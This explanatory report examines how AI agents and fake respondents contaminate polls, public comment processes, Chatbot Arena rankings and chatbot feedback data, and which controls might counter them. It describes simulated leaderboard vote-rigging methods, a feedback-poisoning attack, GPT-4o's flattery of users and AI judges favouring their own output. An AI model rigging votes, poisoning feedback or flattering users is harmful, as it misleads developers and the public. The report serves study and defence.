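Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?* (2026) compares what a cheat could earn on opt-in panels and on Pew's own panel. Someone with five opt-in accounts, each taking 200 one-dollar surveys a day, could make $30,000 a month. A member of Pew's panel takes fewer than two surveys a month, at an average of $11 each, and could make about $22 a month. Pew acknowledges that its members could use AI, but argues that nobody can do so on a large scale. Pew has an interest in this comparison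 because it runs a probability panel, but Westwood also thinks polls based on random addresses are probably immune to his kind of attack.

Probability sampling keeps one person from answering as a hundred respondents, but a genuine panel member can still ask a chatbot what to think. Pew's February 2026 survey on AI, *American Trends Panel Wave 187*, had 5,119 respondents. For agents to make up 5% of them, about 256 separately selected people would have had to delegate their answers, each for a reward of a few dollars.

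Official statistics on AI use have similar protection when the agency chooses the respondents. The US Census Bureau, for example, selects businesses from its own register for its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks about AI. An office worker could still have an agent fill in the form. The answer might be correct if the agent took it from the company's records, because the question is about what the business does. An agent's answer to a question about the worker's own opinion would be much harder to defend.

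Many surveys about AI do not have this protection. Ivanovska, Bosnjak and Vehovar (2026) write in *Data Quality in Estimates from Probability-Based Online Panels* that general population surveys increasingly use non-random samples, which often give worse estimates. They add that many official and academic surveys have moved to online panels recruited at random. Some pollsters mix the methods. Verasight recruits people through random addresses and text messages, but also through online advertising, so its exposure probably lies between that of random and non-random samples.

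In a March 2026 Verasight poll, 80% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI bots are answering surveys used for public decisions. Verasight's panel had an 8.6% failure rate in the test by Zhang and colleagues. If as many as 8.6% of the poll's respondents were agents and the rest were typical members of the public, the true share of concerned people would be between 78% and 88%, which is still a majority.

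Suspicious responses did differ from the rest on at least one question about AI. Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it is to complete surveys with AI. The average rating was 2.47 among responses that failed the tests and 1.04 among those that passed. The MTurk average was far above the in-person group's, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers removed the suspicious responses.

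If pollsters discard everyone who got help from a chatbot, they could underestimate how much people use AI. Sehgal and colleagues found that people who used ChatGPT more were also more likely to use it in studies, so the sample would lose some of the heaviest users. It would be better to discard the assisted opinions but still count the respondent as an AI user, provided there is good evidence that the respondent is a person.

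An opt-in sample can also mislead when it contains no agents, so detecting agents perfectly would not remove every error. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared a 2024 Prolific sample with a nationally representative one and found substantial differences in attitudes to AI, although the Prolific sample closely matched the population by age and sex.

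### From open surveys to public consultations

Surveys are most vulnerable when anyone can open the link. In September 2025, podiatry researchers in Western Australia published an online survey and promoted it through clinics, professional organisations and social media. They expected about 60 responses and had 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and they suspected that AI had generated most of them, according to *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research*. The jump was obvious because they knew roughly how many responses to expect. If an attacker had added only 30, the fake responses would have been much harder to notice and could still have made up nearly half the data.

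A government consultation is meant to be open to everyone, and the agency running it often can't predict how many people will respond. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally, and received more than 22 million. An investigation by the New York attorney general, published in 2021, concluded that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

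Both sides had benefited from fake comments. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced more than 8.5 million in favour of repeal. It had hired marketing firms to find supporters, partly by offering rewards such as gift cards, but several firms used real people's names and made up their consent. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about this. A 19-year-old college student used software to submit more than 7.7 million comments against repeal under made-up names.

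None of this required an AI agent. The marketing firms, like a publisher who buys bots, were paid for records that were supposed to represent people, and inventing the records was cheaper than finding the people. The student was not paid for records and may have wanted only to affect the count. Investigators could search for duplicates because many of the fake comments repeated the same wording. That search is far less useful now that a language model can word each comment differently.

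A 2025 campaign in Southern California shows how hard it has become to establish who wrote the comments sent to a public agency. The region's air-quality agency received more than 20,000 emails opposing proposed rules to reduce pollution from gas furnaces and water heaters, and its board rejected the rules. The *Los Angeles Times* later reported that the campaign had used CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered tools for contacting officials. When the agency's staff asked some of the apparent senders to confirm their messages, at least three said they had not written them.

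Those replies are evidence that somebody used people's names without permission. They do not show how many of the 20,000 messages were false, or whether a person or an AI wrote the text. It is unclear whether the messages changed the outcome, since the board also heard from businesses and other opponents of the rules.

A comment written with AI can also be genuine. In *Whose Voice Counts?*, Arsenault and Kreps (2026) had participants draft public comments with and without a language model, and found that the model made writing significantly easier. With that help, someone who understands how a rule would affect them but struggles with official language may be able to take part for the first time. An agency that rejected every comment with signs of AI would exclude that person as well as the fraudsters.

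How an agency should handle a false comment depends on how it uses the comment. US agencies are supposed to consider the substance of comments. The number of comments is a poor measure of public opinion even when every one is real, because the people who comment are not a random sample of the public. If an agent points out an error in a cost estimate, officials can check the calculation without knowing who sent it. But if a commenter claims to be a pensioner who cannot afford a new furnace, the comment's value as evidence depends on whether that pensioner exists.

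## Can AI agents distort the ratings used to train and rank models?

In simulations, about three thousand targeted votes can lift an AI model from fifth place to first on a public leaderboard. Researchers ran these simulations on archived votes to avoid corrupting a live ranking. Most of the distortions seen in practice began with people, such as paid workers who let a chatbot do their work and users who reward flattery.

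### How a preference becomes a number

To collect preference data, a developer typically shows a rater two answers to the same question and asks which is better. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, a second AI model that scores answers, and then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly. Developers can also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ordinary users in this process.

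Training can magnify a small bias in ratings. If raters slightly prefer longer answers, the reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores, and the chatbot may end up writing longer answers than any rater wanted. On a leaderboard, the same bias only changes a model's rank.

The best-known leaderboard is Arena, which began as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one, after which the site reveals the names. Arena's *FAQ* explains that only votes on unnamed models count towards the ranking, and that the site turns them into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. The model chooses ratings so that the gap between two competitors predicts how often one beats the other. On the scale Arena uses, which comes from the Elo ratings of chess players:

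chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

Equal ratings give each model a 50% chance, and a lead of 400 points gives the stronger one 91%. The formula also works in reverse, from votes to a gap:

gap = 400 × log₁₀(A's share of votes ÷ B's share)

Suppose two models, A and B, are equally good, so people split evenly between them, but 5% of the votes in their matches come from agents that always choose A. A's share is then 0.95 × 50 + 5 = 52.5%, and the rating gap is 400 × log₁₀(52.5 ÷ 47.5), or about 17 points. As in a survey, more votes only make the false lead look more certain, because the gap's standard error falls from 11 points with 1,000 votes between the two models to 3.5 points with 10,000.

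Agents that vote at random do less harm. If people prefer model A to model B 60% of the time, A's true rating lead over B is about 70 points. When 5% of the votes are random, A's share drops to 59.5% and its lead to 67 points, but A stays ahead.

### Simulated attacks on Chatbot Arena

Hiding the models' names is supposed to stop people from voting for a favourite. Huang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that this protection is weak. Using answers from 22 models, they could usually recognise a chosen model more than 95% of the time with a simple statistical comparison of the words in an answer.

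They then used about 1.7 million past votes to simulate an attacker who voted for one model whenever it seemed to appear and otherwise abstained. The fifth-ranked model needed 3,127 of these votes to reach first place. The attacker had to start about 206,000 matches to cast them, because each match features only two of the site's many models. Models at the bottom had fewer votes and were easier to move. The model in 129th place rose to 125th with 381 of the attacker's votes.

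*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a strategy that wastes fewer matches. The Bradley–Terry model fits all the ratings together, so a vote can help a model that isn't in the match. If the favoured model is just behind model B, a vote for model C against B lowers B's rating and may let the favoured model overtake it. With 20,000 votes, this strategy raised the chosen models by about ten places on average, compared with about four from voting only in their own matches. These gains assume the attacker knows which models are playing. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models, where the attacker had to guess their identities, the average gain was three to five places.

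In November 2026, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, reported similar experiments on a smaller archive of votes.

| Simulation | Votes in the archive | Attacker's votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 1.7 million | 3,127, from 206,000 matches | Fifth place to first |
| Min and colleagues | 1.7 million | 20,000 | About ten places up |
| Fleisig and colleagues | 100,000 | Up to 2,000 | Two or three places up |

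Changes in rank are a poor way to compare these results, because where scores are close together, a few points can move a model past several others. Fleisig and colleagues found that models just below such a cluster were among the easiest to move.

They also simulated an attack in which every vote is honest. The attacker picks a language or subject in which the favoured model does well, asks questions only in that category, and votes for the better answer each time. Extra matches in Hungarian raised the model Reka Core from 33rd place to 18th. A filter for dishonest votes would not detect this attack. The leaderboard's operators could notice a flood of Hungarian questions, but the attacker could choose a less noticeable category, and an agent could easily write thousands of varied questions to fit it.

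Nobody ran these attacks on the live site. Chatbot Arena told Huang and colleagues that, as of January 2025, it knew of no attempt to manipulate its leaderboard. An anonymous internet user claimed to have shifted the rankings and won money by betting on them. The platform disputed this, and the public exchange did not settle whether the votes had counted.

### What an attack costs, and what might stop it

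Huang and colleagues estimate that the attack would cost about $440 if the site had no defences, nearly all of it for training the program that recognises the favoured model. Chatbot Arena has always had some defences, so this estimate is for a hypothetical site.

One way to make an attack more expensive is to ignore votes on prompts that have already been used. The attacker then needs new prompts and has to train the program to recognise the model's answers to each one, which costs about $2.20 per prompt, or roughly $450,000 for 206,000 matches. If the attacker could reuse each prompt until it produced a vote, 3,127 prompts would be enough, at a cost of about $7,000. Either sum would deter a prankster, but perhaps not a company whose sales and funding depend partly on its ranking.

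A leaderboard can also compare each voter's record with normal voting patterns. In Huang and colleagues' tests, this exposed an attacker who voted at random when the model they were promoting was absent, but not one who used the public ranking in those matches to vote for the higher-placed model. Huang and colleagues suggested publishing slightly altered ratings so that votes copied from them could be detected. Larger alterations make copying easier to detect but make the ranking less accurate for honest readers. Ad-verification vendors face a similar choice when they decide how much detail to put in their reports.

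Min and colleagues tried discarding votes that went against a clear favourite. At the strictest setting they tested, their attack still raised a model's rank by six or seven places, down from nine or ten at the loosest. Such a rule also discards honest votes against the favourite, which could hold back a new model that is better than its early rating suggests.

### Picking the best of many versions

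A developer can distort a leaderboard without any false votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Chatbot Arena had let a small group of companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. In the paper's simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points.

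Part of such a gain is luck. Suppose a company enters 50 identical versions and each receives 3,000 votes. Each rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of the 50 will typically come out about 14 points too high. LMArena, in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and argued that it fades as new votes come in. With that many votes, luck alone could not produce a 100-point gain from ten versions. The versions would have to differ in quality, and choosing the best would then be partly ordinary product development. But Singh and colleagues also entered identical or nearly identical models on the real site and found that multiple entries gave an advantage there too.

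Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), lets any developer test several unreleased versions of a model. If one of them is later released, Arena marks its score "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. New votes from people will gradually correct a score that was high by chance, but not one that agents have inflated if those agents keep voting.

Developers could also enter decoys, which are models that lose to the one they want to promote but do well against its rivals. Fleisig and colleagues simulated adding up to ten copies of a decoy. Most promoted models rose between one and seven places, and the largest gain was 15. Combining decoys with carefully chosen prompts raised one model by 45 places. Giving less weight to wins by low-ranked models cut the largest gain from decoys alone to eight places, but slightly raised the average gain.

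### Arena's current filters

Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). In January 2026 it began applying its other filters more consistently, including one for answers that reveal a model's identity, and started removing duplicate votes from its image and video rankings. In May it corrected for two biases in a new set of votes. Visitors had favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage when a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the conversation.

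Arena described the anomalous users as people who vote arbitrarily instead of on the quality of the answers. Filtering them out should remove many careless clickers and simple bots. But an agent that reads both answers and picks the one it rates higher does not vote arbitrarily, and its choices may look more consistent than a person's. The announcement did not include the number of votes the filter removes, so outsiders cannot judge how many agents it catches or how many people with unusual tastes lose their votes.

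Other protections act on accounts and connections. By January 2025, the site already used Cloudflare's bot protection and limited how fast a visitor could act. It was also adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs. However, its FAQ invites visitors to submit as many votes as they like.

Having many votes gives a ranking some protection from manipulation. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of false votes an attacker needs grows roughly in line with the number of real ones. Arena (2026) reports more than 82 million votes and more than 10 million monthly users, but the votes are spread over many rankings. The main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, while the ones for code and search have closer to 100,000, so a couple of thousand false votes could affect those rankings.

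Arena also sells evaluations to AI companies, including some whose models it ranks. Like an ad-verification vendor, it needs customers to trust its figures and has little to gain from announcing that some of its voters were agents.

### Paid raters who use chatbots

Some paid workers soon began using language models to do their tasks. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts. They estimated that 33 to 46% of the workers had used a language model, based on keystrokes and a classifier for AI-written text.

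A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated AI use at around 30% on another summarising task when workers got no instructions about it. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that by about half. The summaries written with AI were good but resembled one another. Developers could easily miss this contamination, because each summary would pass a quality check on its own and the loss of variety would show only across the whole collection.

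These figures are out of date, and they concern writing. A rater who compares two answers only has to click, so a chatbot saves less effort, at least when the answers are short. Raters have more reason to use one when they must check two long pieces of code. A click also leaves less evidence of chatbot use than a paragraph would. Disabling copy and paste does little to stop an agent that can read the screen and click the button itself.

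Sehgal and colleagues found that some people on Prolific let a chatbot choose for them. The rate of AI assistance there was low, but it may not be as low among the contractors who rate chatbots for AI companies. Neither their study nor the two from 2023 measured how many of the comparisons behind commercial AI models came from agents.

### Why agents' votes lean one way

An agent that rates answers for a lazy worker may favour its own model's answers without being told to, because language models tend to rate their own writing highly. Arena (2026) reported in September that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. At that rate, a model whose answers people chose half the time would choose them itself 85% of the time. If agents running on that model cast 5% of the votes, it would get 51.75% of the total, a lead of about 12 rating points over an equally good rival.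 That is more than two thirds of the lead that deliberate cheating produced in the earlier example.

The research group Epoch AI tested recent models on tasks drawn from its own work. It reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that the models preferred their own output to better human work.

Workers would probably use the most popular chatbots, so self-preference would tend to help the largest developers. If half the agents ran on model A and half on model B, the bias would roughly cancel in matches between those two. But both A and B would gain in matches against a small company's model that hardly anyone uses as an agent.

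Training could amplify the effects of this preference. Suppose a developer pays for comparisons between its new model and a competitor's, and some raters use the developer's previous model to choose. If the new model writes like the old one, its answers win more often, and training on those ratings pushes it further towards the same style. The developer might take the rising scores as progress. This scenario follows from the self-preference findings, but they come from deliberate tests of AI judges and do not show how often it happens in commercial rating work.

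### AI raters that work in the open

Many AI judges do not contaminate ratings, because the people who use the results know about the judges. Arena launched AutoEval in July 2026, according to its *Product Changelog* (2026). AutoEval ranks a new model before people have voted on it, using a reward model trained on millions of visitors' choices. The reward model scores two answers to a real user's prompt and converts the difference into a probability that people would prefer the first. Arena labels the resulting rating "AutoEval" and updates it once enough human votes arrive.

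To test the system, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to rank models released later. Its ranking had a correlation of more than 0.98 with the ranking from live votes, and it picked the right winner in more than 90% of pairs when the true gap was over 10 points. The reward model also predicted people's votes 8 to 10% more accurately than general-purpose models did, a further sign that an ordinary agent votes differently from a person.

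Errors are easier to correct when AI raters are used openly. If Arena finds that its reward model favours long answers, it can correct the model and rerun the votes. It cannot correct for votes from agents posing as visitors, because it doesn't know which votes to remove.

But disclosed AI raters can inherit bias from hidden agents. If agents that favor AI-like prose supplied some of the votes in the training data, the reward model would learn their preferences along with people's. A close match with later votes would not reveal this bias, because those votes would include agents' votes too. Arena's test shows that AutoEval reproduces the live leaderboard very well, but its rankings are only as reliable as the leaderboard's.

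Arena also uses AI judges to look for misconduct by agents, such as deleting files without permission. Since November 2026, it has used judges from several companies and flagged a session only when most of them agree, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026). This limits the influence of any one company's model, but less than a panel of independent people would, because models often make the same mistakes.

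### Thumbs-up clicks from ordinary users

Feedback can mislead a developer even when every click comes from a person. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company later said that it had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that this had probably weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. OpenAI did not blame bots for the problem, which arose because people had clicked on what pleased them, and that is not always accurate or good for them.

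A detector that removed every agent would not have fixed this, but agents could make such a signal worse. Most people rarely click on the thumbs, while an agent can do so every time. If people rate 1% of their conversations and agents rate all of theirs, agents that take part in 0.1% of conversations supply about 9% of the ratings. A company that knows its agent traffic is tiny could still have badly contaminated feedback data.

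*LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel et al., 2025) tested what a hostile user could do with feedback alone. Users can only approve or disapprove of what the model has written, but they also control the prompt. The attacker wrote prompts that only sometimes produced a desired statement, then approved the responses that contained it and disapproved of the rest. After training on a few hundred such examples, the model's behaviour also changed in ordinary conversations, including those with users who had never seen the attacker's prompts. Mixing in honest feedback did not remove the effect.

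This is laboratory evidence, and a company that screens its feedback or gives it little weight may be much harder to influence. One person could carry out the attack without an AI agent by clicking a few hundred times. An agent could spread those clicks over many accounts and vary the wording of each prompt, which would make them harder to distinguish from other users' feedback.

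## Which advertising controls would work for AI usage, survey and feedback data?

The measurement controls would transfer fairly well, especially to user counts. A company can report people, agents and unclear cases separately, test its detector on known agents, and correct old figures. Identity checks would help less, because they can show that a person owns an account but not that the person typed the answer. The hardest thing to copy is the buyer who loses money on bots and can ask for it back, because most people who rely on a poll or a chatbot never paid for the data behind it.

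### Reporting people, agents and unknowns separately

Wikipedia already separates human page views from automated ones. In slides for the IETF, an internet standards body, Wikimedia attributed 35% of page views and 65% of its most expensive traffic to bots. Bots cost more to serve because they open obscure pages that the nearest server has not stored.

Outsiders can refine such a breakdown with their own filters. Pew Research Center (2026) started its analysis of Wikipedia's readership from the human figures, then dropped any page with less than 5% or more than 95% of its views from mobile devices. It also left out the article on Cleopatra, because researchers think Google's voice assistant inflated its views by using Cleopatra as an example query. Nobody outside OpenAI can run similar checks on a single weekly total for ChatGPT.

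An AI service could publish the same split for accounts and messages. A leaderboard could publish its ranking with and without suspicious votes. A row for declared agents would be less useful in surveys, because agents that identify themselves don't get paid, but surveys could still report suspected agents and unclear cases.

Reporting a decision rate, the share of records with enough information to judge, would keep unclear cases from being counted as people. Suppose a survey gets 1,000 responses, but 100 come from browsers that block the detection code. If the detector flags 27 of the other 900, the survey should report that 3% of judged responses were flagged, with a decision rate of 90%. Even if the detector made no mistakes, agents could make up between 2.7% and 12.7% of all responses.

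The decision rate for preference data could be very low. An old file that holds only a prompt, two answers and a choice contains nothing that would identify an agent. A developer could publish a decision rate near zero for such a file, which would at least warn people who train on it.

### Planting known agents

Adalytics tested ad verification with visits from known bots, and the same method works outside ad verification. For *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), researchers set up websites, sent AI agents to them and recorded the technical traces the agents left. Because they had sent the agents themselves, they knew which visits to label as automated.

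An auditor could test a live service by opening several hundred accounts, letting agents run them, and checking how many the company counts as people. The company shouldn't know which accounts they are. Planted agents could also vote on a leaderboard, as long as the operator later removed their votes. A survey client could send agents to a panel with the panel's permission, since the agents would otherwise break its rules.

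The auditor also needs participants confirmed to be human, to count false alarms. Survey companies have published both detection and false-alarm results. Gordon reports that CloudResearch's detector caught all the agents in the company's own test and passed more than 99% of people. As with Prolific's test, the result applies only to the agents the company chose to try, so an auditor should also plant agents designed to cheat and replace them often.

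### Correcting figures after publication

Around May 2025, Wikimedia noticed unusually high traffic that looked human and found that it came from bots designed to evade detection. Wikimedia updated its detector and reclassified traffic from March to August, according to Search Engine Journal. The revised human page views were about 8% below those of the same months in 2024. The Media Rating Council generally asks measurers to look back only 14 days, so Wikimedia went much further back than an accredited ad measurer has to.

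Wikimedia could do this because it still had usable records from March, sells no advertising and loses little by publishing a lower number. An AI company about to sell shares would find it harder. But the Media Rating Council expects measurement companies to disclose material changes in method and quantify their effect, and an AI company could adopt that rule for its user counts.

Survey researchers can reissue a percentage in the same way, although fewer people may see the correction than saw the original headline. Preference data is harder to correct. If a developer discovers in June that agents supplied some of January's ratings, the chatbot trained on them is already in use. Removing the ratings does not change the chatbot, so the developer would have to repeat part of the training.

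### An invented monthly report

The following figures are invented and describe a chatbot called SampleChat in March 2027. An account counts as active if it sent at least one message that month.

| SampleChat (invented) | Active accounts | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Judged to be people | 8,200,000 | 600 million |
| Declared agents | 500,000 | 250 million |
| Detected undeclared agents | 300,000 | 90 million |
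| Unknown | 1,000,000 | 60 million |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 1,000 million |
| Decision rate | 90% | 94% |

Three notes would accompany the table:

- An account that both a person and an agent used counts once, as a person. Each message goes in the row of whoever sent it.
- An auditor planted 400 undeclared agents, of which the detector caught 240 (60%). Of 2,000 known people, it wrongly flagged 10 (0.5%).
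- SampleChat has lowered February's figure for people from 8.1 million to 7.9 million, after a new rule identified 200,000 more agents.

Under the first note, which covers delegated agents, someone who chats in the morning and has an agent send 500 messages overnight still counts as one user. The split also lowers the estimate of how much people use the service. Dividing all messages by all accounts gives 100 per account a month, but the accounts judged to be people average only 73 human messages.

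Readers can use the second note to correct the headline number. SampleChat judged 8.5 million accounts, excluding declared agents and unknowns, and flagged 300,000 of them. Using the measured error rates, the correction for imperfect detectors gives about 433,000 undeclared agents and leaves 8.07 million accounts belonging to people. The unknown accounts could raise that to as much as 9.07 million.

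This estimate assumes that the detector catches real agents as often as planted ones. If it caught only 20% of the real ones, about 1.3 million of the accounts it judged would belong to undeclared agents and only 7.2 million to people. The estimate would also still count a person with two accounts twice.

### What a signed request proves

Declared agents are easier to count if nobody can impersonate them. Under the Web Bot Auth protocol, an agent signs each page request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature against a public key that the agent's operator publishes at a web address it controls. Cloudflare proposed the protocol in May 2025, and an IETF working group adopted it in September 2026, according to Rijo's *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (2026).

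Signing agents is probably the easiest identity control to apply to user counts, because a service can count signed agents separately without studying anybody's behaviour. That would suit the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets platforms exclude bots from those counts if they can do so without further tracking.

A valid signature shows only that someone holding a key published at that address signed the request, according to the draft standard *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026). The signature does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. The protocol doesn't authenticate human users or define delegation. Signing is voluntary, and Meunier and Major designed the protocol for honest agents that want websites to recognise them.

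An agent that takes surveys for money therefore won't sign its requests. The protocol could still help with casual misuse, such as the tired store manager who lets a browser's agent finish a questionnaire. For that to work, the browser's maker would have to sign the agent's requests, and the survey site would have to check the signatures.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reviewed public documents on 30 agents and found that only ChatGPT's agent signed its requests. Seven agents published stable identifiers that a website could check, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. The makers of Browser Use advertised that their agent browses "like a human".

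Adoption has grown since. Amazon's agent platform signs its browser traffic, and Google signs some of its agent's requests but advises websites to keep checking IP addresses as well. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Meta began signing some requests around October 12, 2026, without announcing it. Few of its requests carried a signature then. For now, a missing signature is hardly any evidence that the visitor is a person.

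A signature also covers everyone who uses the same company's agent, so the website can't tell one busy user from a thousand occasional ones. Cloudflare's answer is a hashed user ID, a scrambled code that distinguishes the accounts sharing an agent, according to Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026). If 500 visits carried 40 different codes, a news site like Salon could tell they came from 40 accounts, but not whether 40 people read the results.

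### Verified panels and genuine devices

Survey companies can check their members before any survey starts. Verasight's *Solving the "existential threat of large language models to online survey research"* (2025) lists three checks: a US mobile number from a paid carrier, a match with public records such as the voter file, and confirmation that members answer from the place where they registered. Verasight also limits how many surveys a member can take and compares their answers over time. Gordon adds that well-run platforms allow only one account per person, so a cheater can't earn much before someone notices.

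In the independent test of survey platforms, Prolific and Verasight had far fewer suspicious responses than Mechanical Turk, which gives these checks some support. Verasight's argument that its limits leave "no upside" to using a sophisticated agent applies only to someone who wants the payment.

These checks don't reveal who typed the answers. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that logging in shows control of an account, and that a program can also use valid login details. The checks also exclude some honest people, such as those who have only an internet phone number or who appear in few public records. If those people think differently about AI, excluding them introduces a different bias into the panel.

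With device attestation, the maker of a phone or laptop vouches cryptographically that a request came from a genuine device. This would make it expensive to run 10,000 fake phones on a rented server, but an agent in its owner's browser would pass because it runs on a genuine laptop. The Media Rating Council lists attestation among the topics for its AI standards as a way to verify where television ad space comes from, which seems a better use for it than proving who is watching.

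Attestation also gives manufacturers a lot of power. Cloudflare believes people should be able to build their own device or browser and still use the web, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026). It would consider the design a failure if attestation by particular manufacturers became the only workable signal.

The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* describes an alternative called Private Access Control Tokens, which Cloudflare announced with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify in June 2026. A site that knows a visitor well gives the browser an anonymous token, which the browser can show to other sites. According to TechSpot, the token proves that a human is involved or that an agent is acting for one. That may be enough for blocking abuse, but not for counting people, because the token doesn't distinguish between the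 two cases. The system is still a proposal, and Mozilla's *PACT* discusses unsolved problems.

### Personhood credentials and rented identities

A personhood credential is a stronger version of the same idea. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a digital credential that lets someone prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing who they are. An issuer, such as a government, gives each person at most one. The holder has a different pseudonym on each site, so neither the sites nor the issuer can link the person's activities across sites.

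This would make large-scale fakery much harder. If each credential allowed only one response, an attacker would need 97 people's credentials to carry out the worst case Westwood calculated for an election poll. Adler and colleagues favour several issuers, so that no single one becomes too powerful, but each person could then hold several credentials. If a pollster accepted five issuers and could not tell which credentials belonged to the same person, the attacker would need credentials from only 20 people.

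A leaderboard would have to limit how many matches a person can start, not just how many votes they cast. The simulated attacker who lifted a model from fifth place to first started about 206,000 matches. If each credential allowed 100 matches a month, the attacker would need about 2,060 credentials to finish within a month. A large technology company has that many employees. The limit would also stop some enthusiastic honest voters.

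None of this proves that the credential's holder gave the answer. Suppose 1,000 people join a survey with valid credentials and 50 of them hand the questionnaire to an agent. All 1,000 pass the credential check, but 5% of the responses come from agents. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a dating site would struggle to notice that a verified user had passed an account to an AI after signing up, and would have to look for signs such as activity at all hours. The site would then be detecting agents by their behaviour again.

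People could also rent out their credentials. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" wherever a service puts no limit on a credential's use. Workers would verify accounts and hand them to AI, much as people are now paid a fraction of a cent to solve a CAPTCHA for a bot. Limiting each credential's use would raise the price. Requiring holders to reverify periodically would make a stolen or sold credential less useful, but a willing seller can show up for the check. Even at $50 each, 97 borrowed identities would cost $4,850, which is not much for a political campaign.

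The largest existing system that Adler and colleagues mention is Worldcoin, now called World, which had announced 6 million sign-ups by July 2024. In October 2026, World made its identity app available in more than 150 countries, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026). Users must still visit an Orb, the company's scanning device, to get its "Proof of Human". World launched tools for banks and AI agents the same month, according to Singal's *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (2026). None of these announcements is evidence about who answers a survey after the scan.

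Credentials based on government documents would exclude the around 850 million people who have no official identification, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, and an issuer could create false ones for its own use. People may also speak less freely if they fear that somebody can trace their answers, even when the cryptography prevents it. In a survey on a sensitive subject, that fear could distort the results more than a few AI agents would.

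For most surveys and ratings, a personhood credential therefore makes sense as a way to limit repeat entries. It might be worth the trouble on a leaderboard that attracts attackers, or in a public consultation where it is optional. A pollster who made it compulsory would need to check who dropped out.

### Who pays the auditor, and who pays for mistakes?

In advertising, the company that measures the ads pays for its own audit. If AI companies likewise paid for audits of their user counts, the auditors would have a reason not to upset them. Adler and colleagues suggest independent audits of AI-driven accounts on large platforms, and government grants for research on the subject. They note that there is no standard method for counting such accounts. A company that Musk hired to study Twitter's bots claimed to have compared several social networks, but Adler and colleagues could not find its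 data or methods.

A regulator could choose the auditor and charge the company for the audit, much as the EU already charges very large platforms a supervisory fee. For surveys, universities or newspapers that buy from the same panels could share the cost of planting AI agents in them.

The auditor also needs the raw records, because totals already reflect the company decisions under review. Outsiders have lost access to such data in some places. In 2023, Twitter ended free access to an interface that researchers had used to estimate how many accounts were bots. Chatbot records are far more private because they contain people's conversations. But an auditor could do much of the work without reading the conversations, by using message times, connection type and account history, and could inspect this data on the company's premises.

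Penalties should depend on how many agents get through, but Prolific's compensation covers only those that somebody detects. A client could plant 100 agents and get part of the fee back for each one after the tenth that passed. The contract would also have to penalise the panel for rejecting people known to be real, or the panel could protect itself by rejecting anyone unusual. Wrongful rejections matter to panel members too, because according to Gordon, someone caught cheating faces permanent exclusion, lost earnings and blacklisting across platforms. Anyone wrongly flagged by a detector needs a way to appeal.

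Refund contracts are probably the advertising control that would transfer to AI ratings with the least change. They work in advertising because the advertiser pays for the clicks and can compare them with its sales. An AI developer that buys ratings is in nearly the same position. It pays for each comparison, can mix in comparisons by trusted raters as a check, and can refuse to pay a supplier whose workers let chatbots make the comparisons.

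A poll's client can also demand a refund, but the voters and officials who read the result can't, and they may never learn that it was wrong. Someone who gets bad advice from a chatbot has even less chance of tracing it to contaminated ratings. Investors who rely on a false user count may at least have a claim under securities law. When the people misled have no contract, someone else has to check for errors for them, and often no one is currently responsible for doing so.

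### Where the comparison with advertising breaks down

AI agents that act on people's behalf weaken the case for excluding all automation. Cloudflare writes that "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans." In HUMAN Security data reported by PPC Land, the rates of benign and malicious automation in 2025 differed by only half of one percent, so a rule that treated all automation as fraud would have been wrong about as often as it was right.

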